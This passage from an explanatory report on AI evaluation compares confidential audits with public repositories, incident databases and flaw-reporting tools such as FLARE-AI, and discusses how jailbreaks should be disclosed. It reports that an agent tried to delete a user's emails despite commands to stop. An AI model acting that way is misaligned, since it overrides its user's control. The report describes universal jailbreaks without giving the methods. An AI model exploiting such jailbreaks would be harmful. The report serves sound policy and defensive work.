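The necessary details are often missing. In 98 per cent of the results, there was no record of which service ran the model, although the same model can give different answers on different services. A shared format helps readers notice that details are missing, but it cannot supply them.

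Batzner and colleagues also showed why individual answers are worth publishing. They reran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared the answers with HELM's. In one test, HELM's records for the model Pythia contained only empty answers, all scored zero. When the researchers ran Pythia themselves, it gave answers and scored slightly above zero. The original zeros therefore came at least partly from a technical fault, which someone who saw only the final score would have mistaken for poor performance by the model.

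Sharing results also saves money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating just the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, not counting failed attempts or expensive tests of AI agents.

### Incidents and flaws

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the press. Incident 1542 concerns an agent built with OpenClaw, software that lets a model act on a user's behalf. The agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite commands to stop. The event took place in February 2026, but the database did not add it until between May and July.

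*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 incidents in those three months. Scams and impersonation accounted for 27 of them, and agents, hacking and similar misuse for 11. Atherton warns that such numbers do not measure how often harm occurs. Many of the added incidents come from Kosovo because he looked into reports about an election there and then searched back through the local news. Another added incident concerns an earthquake warning system that failed in February 2023. The database can still show that a kind of harm has happened and preserve cases that the international press ignored.

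The number of reports in the database rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), although greater press interest may explain some of the increase. An OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, nearly 12 times the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database in July. The two figures are hard to compare because the projects collect and count events differently. Both rely on news coverage, so neither could have recorded the break-ins during Irregular's tests before somebody disclosed them.

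The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) lists weaknesses whether or not they have caused harm. It distinguishes a report, which documents one occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that keeps recurring. Report AVID-2026-R0010 describes a path traversal flaw in DB-GPT, a tool for building AI applications that work with databases. In a path traversal attack, someone manipulates a file address to reach files outside the folder the program is supposed to use. A test of the language model alone would not find this flaw, because it is in the software around the model.

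AVID says its rebuilt 2026 release added 277 reports. The project can also turn results from Inspect tests into reports, starting with two tests of bias. An independent researcher can therefore run a public test on a new model and publish a failure where others will find it.

### A common way to report flaws

A researcher who discovers a flaw in an AI model may not know where to send it. In 2025 more than 30 researchers, led by Shayne Longpre of MIT, proposed a remedy, according to MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts:

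- **A standard report.** Researchers would describe each flaw in the same format and follow rules of good faith, such as protecting users' privacy and doing them no harm.
- **Legal protection.** Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow these rules or ban their accounts. Such a promise is called a safe harbour.
- **A Disclosure Coordination Center.** This body would pass reports between developers and let the public follow whether they fix the flaws.

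Researchers need legal protection because testing a model can break its developer's rules. Tarn can't tell whether someone who asks Tarn 4 how to make a nerve agent is checking the safeguards or planning an attack. A coordination centre is useful because flaws often transfer between models. A method that defeats one company's model may work on others with similar training data or design, but a researcher who reports it to one company has no guarantee that the others will hear about it.

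The main practical result so far is FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool. Before building it, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three accepted anonymous reports. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from the American non-profit MITRE had 53. Few systems asked for the exact version of the model and how the researcher had accessed it, details developers need to fix a flaw. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

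A researcher reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the tool refers the researcher to the authorities, because even possessing the material as evidence may be a crime. Otherwise the researcher fills in up to 30 fields, six of them required, then selects the developers, databases and security agencies that should receive the report. FLARE-AI keeps no copy by default.

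The tool was still a demonstration when it came out in July 2026. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*), but researchers can download a report and send it themselves. Longpre and colleagues leave the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs to later research. They also acknowledge that any central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

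### Private reports and public records in software security

Software companies have long used both private checks and public records. A company that commissions a penetration test usually decides who may read the result. SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm examines how a company protects its customers' data, are also private. Customers often have to sign a confidentiality agreement to see one. A Type I report covers whether the protections were well designed on a particular date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a longer period.

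The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system is public and gives each known flaw its own number, so a bank, its software supplier and a government agency can be sure they are talking about the same one. An entry describes the flaw and the products it affects.

Suppliers normally need time to repair a flaw before the public hears about it. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has arranged this delay since 1988, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which calls for a similar body for AI. The centre accepts reports, tells every affected supplier, and publishes an advisory once repairs are available, so no single supplier can keep the flaw secret forever.

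AI models only partly fit this system. A conventional software flaw has a list of affected versions, and users can check whether they have installed the fix. A jailbreak may work in three attempts out of ten, and the developer of a hosted model can change its safeguards without telling anyone. The fix may also block only the wording in the report. Google says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines and does not consider disclosure programmes the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. If they are right, a report on even one jailbreak could be very useful.

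Another tool, Mozilla's cargo-vet, lets organisations reuse one another's reviews. Programs in the Rust language often include many packages written by strangers. A programmer who has checked version 1.4 of a package can record the version and the criteria it met. Another company that trusts her employer can accept this record instead of reviewing the package itself. If version 1.5 changes only 40 lines, a reviewer can check just those lines.

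AI evaluators could use a similar system to avoid repeating work. If AISI had already tested Tarn 4 for hacking ability, another evaluator could accept the result and spend her week on biology. But she would have to know that AISI had tested the same version with the same safeguards and settings, and evaluators often fail to record these details. She also could not check an updated model by looking only at what had changed, because a little extra training can affect answers on almost any subject.

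### One jailbreak, ten days before launch

How a flaw reaches a developer affects who hears about it and when. Suppose someone finds a universal jailbreak ten days before Tarn launches Tarn 4.

If a contract tester for Tarn finds the method, she can try it on Tarn 4 itself and send Tarn the prompts and answers the same day. Tarn might retrain a classifier within a week and ask her to attack it again. In the best case, no customer uses a version with the flaw.

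But Tarn decides how serious the problem is. If it calls the jailbreak minor and launches anyway, the contract may forbid the tester to warn anyone, including competitors whose models she suspects are vulnerable to the same method. Tarn's customers would see only a system card that mentions outside testing.

An independent researcher has no access to Tarn 4 before the launch. Suppose she finds the same method in Tarn 3, which is already on sale. She could apply to Tarn's paid bug bounty, but she might have to wait for acceptance and sign a confidentiality agreement. If she posted the method on social media instead, every developer could see it within hours, but so could anyone who wanted help with a weapon.

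With FLARE-AI, she could describe the jailbreak once and send the report to several developers. Tarn would still have time to try the method on Tarn 4 before the launch if it had agreed to receive such reports or someone there read the email, but it would not have to reply.

AVID could publish a report on the jailbreak once developers had fixed it. If a criminal used the jailbreak before then and the press found out, the incident might also appear in the AI Incident Database. A contributor could then write a test based on the method and list it in Inspect Evals, so that evaluators could check future models for the same weakness. These repositories would help later developers more than Tarn's first customers.

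Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a permanent, independent clearinghouse that would grade the jailbreak, notify all affected developers and governments at once, and set a publication date. This would prevent Tarn from hiding the problem indefinitely, but it would not necessarily delay the launch. If the clearinghouse gave developers 90 days to respond, Tarn 4 could be on sale for 80 of those days before the public learned about the jailbreak.

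### The two models compared

| | Contractor-led audit | Shared public repository |
|---|---|---|
| Access before release | Possible if the developer agrees | Usually none for closed models |
| Depth | May include internal records and versions without safeguards | Mostly what ordinary users and researchers can observe |
| Repeatability | Only for people with the same access | Open to anyone, but records often lack important settings |
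| Coverage | The models and questions in the contract | Thousands of models, very unevenly |
| Speed | Can reach the developer before launch | From hours for a direct report to years for an old incident |
| Cost | Hundreds of thousands of dollars or more | Low for each user, but someone must fund the upkeep |
| Independence | The developer often chooses the auditor | No single client, but developers may contribute results or money |
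| Risk of misuse | An evaluator may leak secrets or lose credentials | Attackers can read the tests and flaw reports too |

A contractor has a clear advantage in answering questions about one unreleased model. METR's questions about how Anthropic trained its models, for example, needed answers from inside the company. For questions about the whole industry, such as whether open models are catching up with closed ones, a collection of results on thousands of models is more useful than a few confidential reports.

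Repeated tests are valuable only if the results are stable. Abbas and colleagues describe a way to decide how many times to ask each question. They first ask a model 100 questions ten times each. They then choose a number of repetitions *K* for which

*average variance within a question* / *K*

is much smaller than the variance between the questions' average scores. If the first variance is 0.10 and the second is 0.15, asking once leaves a lot of random error. Asking five times reduces the left side to 0.02, and further repetitions would add little. A public repository can publish this calculation with the result. Readers of a confidential audit often cannot tell whether the evaluator asked once or a hundred times.

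There is little evidence on how many flaws public repositories and contractor-led audits each find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them used simple combinations of publicly known techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Developers had therefore left many weaknesses for outsiders to find, but contractors had not necessarily missed them, because a developer may have known about a jailbreak and released the model anyway.

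Developers could publish how many jailbreaks contractors report, how many outsiders report, and how many appear on both lists. Readers could then roughly estimate how many remain undiscovered. Suppose contractors find 20 jailbreaks in Tarn 4, outsiders find 30, and 6 are on both lists. The contractors have found 6 of the outsiders' 30, or a fifth. If they have also found a fifth of all the jailbreaks, there are about 100 in total. The two groups together have found 44, so about 56 are still unknown. The true number would probably be higher, because both groups are likely to find the easiest jailbreaks, which inflates the overlap.

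### Why public tests and rankings can mislead

Questions from a public test can end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination. If a test has 200 questions and Tarn 4 can answer 60 per cent without having seen them before, it should score 120. But if 50 of the questions were in its training data and it has learned all their answers, it will score 50 on those and about 90 on the rest, a total of 140. Its score would rise from 60 to 70 per cent even though it is no better at the subject.

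*BenchMarker* presents a tool that checks multiple-choice tests for contamination, badly written questions, and shortcuts that let a model guess the answer. Keeping questions private protects better against contamination, but Abbas and colleagues point out that outsiders have no standard way to use a private test without risking its exposure. Even a careful evaluator has to send the questions to the developer's servers if she can reach the model only through its interface.

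Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Users of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 equally good versions were each scored with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the advantage may be genuine, but readers cannot tell how much.

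Large companies also received more of the users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their data ends in April 2025, and the Arena may have changed its rules since then.

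Public results can be as hard to use as a redacted report. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* presents a trial version of a jailbreak test that compares how safely a system behaves with and without an attack. It reports that none of the tested systems received the top grade but omits their names, so readers can't tell which products to avoid.

Repositories also hold the most test results for well-known models. Excluding human test-takers, five companies made 23 of the 24 most frequently tested systems in Every Eval Ever. A dangerous model from a little-known developer could go unnoticed even though anyone was free to test it.

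Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in a widely used test can spread to many studies, and that researchers who all use the same collection may overlook the same abilities. A test of harmful abilities can also help someone train a model to be more harmful, because they can use its score to measure their progress.

Most repositories have too little money to deal with all these problems. Inspect Evals once needed $50,000 to continue its work while it looked for new donors. The AI Incident Database planned to raise money from companies that sell AI safety and compliance services, and offered them direct input into its development. These companies could improve the database, but they could also steer it towards incidents that help sell their services.

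### What confidentiality costs

Keeping a jailbreak secret makes sense until the developer has fixed it, but confidentiality agreements often last much longer. Under Anthropic's bug bounty, participants may not disclose even a fixed jailbreak without permission. OpenAI's bounty agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Audit contracts can contain similar terms.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that the companies listen to FAR.AI but dispute how serious its findings are, set their own deadlines for fixes and do not promise to act. Barton-Cooper once emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply.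 Both writers have an interest in stronger disclosure rules, which would give them more influence, but their account is consistent with the narrow access and redactions that other evaluators have reported.

Developers may have a legal reason not to investigate. If Tarn confirms in writing that a jailbreak is dangerous and somebody later uses it, the victims could cite the record to argue that Tarn was negligent. A promise not to sue researchers does not remove this incentive. A law that required developers to acknowledge reports and set a deadline for repairs would address it more directly.

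Secrecy also makes evaluators repeat one another's work. A contractor who spends four days fixing a faulty test cannot help the next contractor if the correction is confidential. This is especially wasteful before a release, when evaluators are short of time. Secrecy also makes client pressure harder to detect, because outsiders cannot compare the auditor's original findings with the published version.

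Anthropic has shown that a more open system is possible. After the US government reportedly suspended access to its Claude Fable 5 model over a hacking jailbreak, the company set up a programme for reporting similar flaws. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons, for which Anthropic still uses its closed bounty. Some details about weapons should probably never become public, but that does not explain why a researcher could not privately warn another developer.

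### Sharing part of an audit

An audit does not have to be completely public or completely secret. Tarn and its evaluator could start from the split that Brundage and colleagues propose, between a full report and a public summary, and extend it to test code and flaws:

- **The full report** would go to Tarn's board and, where the law allows, to a regulator. It would contain the dangerous prompts, the model's answers and evidence from Tarn's records.
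- **A public summary** would appear with the model. It would name the version, say which safeguards were on, describe the evaluator's access and time, and state the main findings.
- **The test code** would be public, with harmless sample questions. The evaluator would keep the dangerous questions private and replace them from time to time.
- **Details of a flaw** would go to every affected developer immediately. The public would receive a general description after a repair or when a fixed period ended.

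Parts of this arrangement already exist. UK AISI keeps some of its hacking and weapons tests private but shares the software that runs many of its evaluations. It has also published more of its working methods, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. AILuminate similarly makes some of its questions public and keeps others private. Outsiders who inspect the code and try the sample questions can find many faults without seeing anything useful to an attacker, but they cannot tell whether the private questions are good.

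The public summary would be more credible if the evaluator also published a digital fingerprint of the full report on the day of release. This is a short code calculated from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single word. A court or regulator that later obtained the report could use the code to confirm that nobody had rewritten it after an accident.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that agreements about flaw details should cover harmful answers and complete prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a reasonable delay. Researchers should also be free to tell governments and other affected developers immediately. Under the proposal, developers would fund the clearinghouse's rewards to researchers, so the clearinghouse would need rules to stop developers from withdrawing the money after an embarrassing report.

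Delayed disclosure works best for models that run only on the developer's own servers. If a jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, old copies will remain vulnerable however long the clearinghouse waits. The clearinghouse could still warn the public which models are affected, but it might have to keep the method secret permanently.
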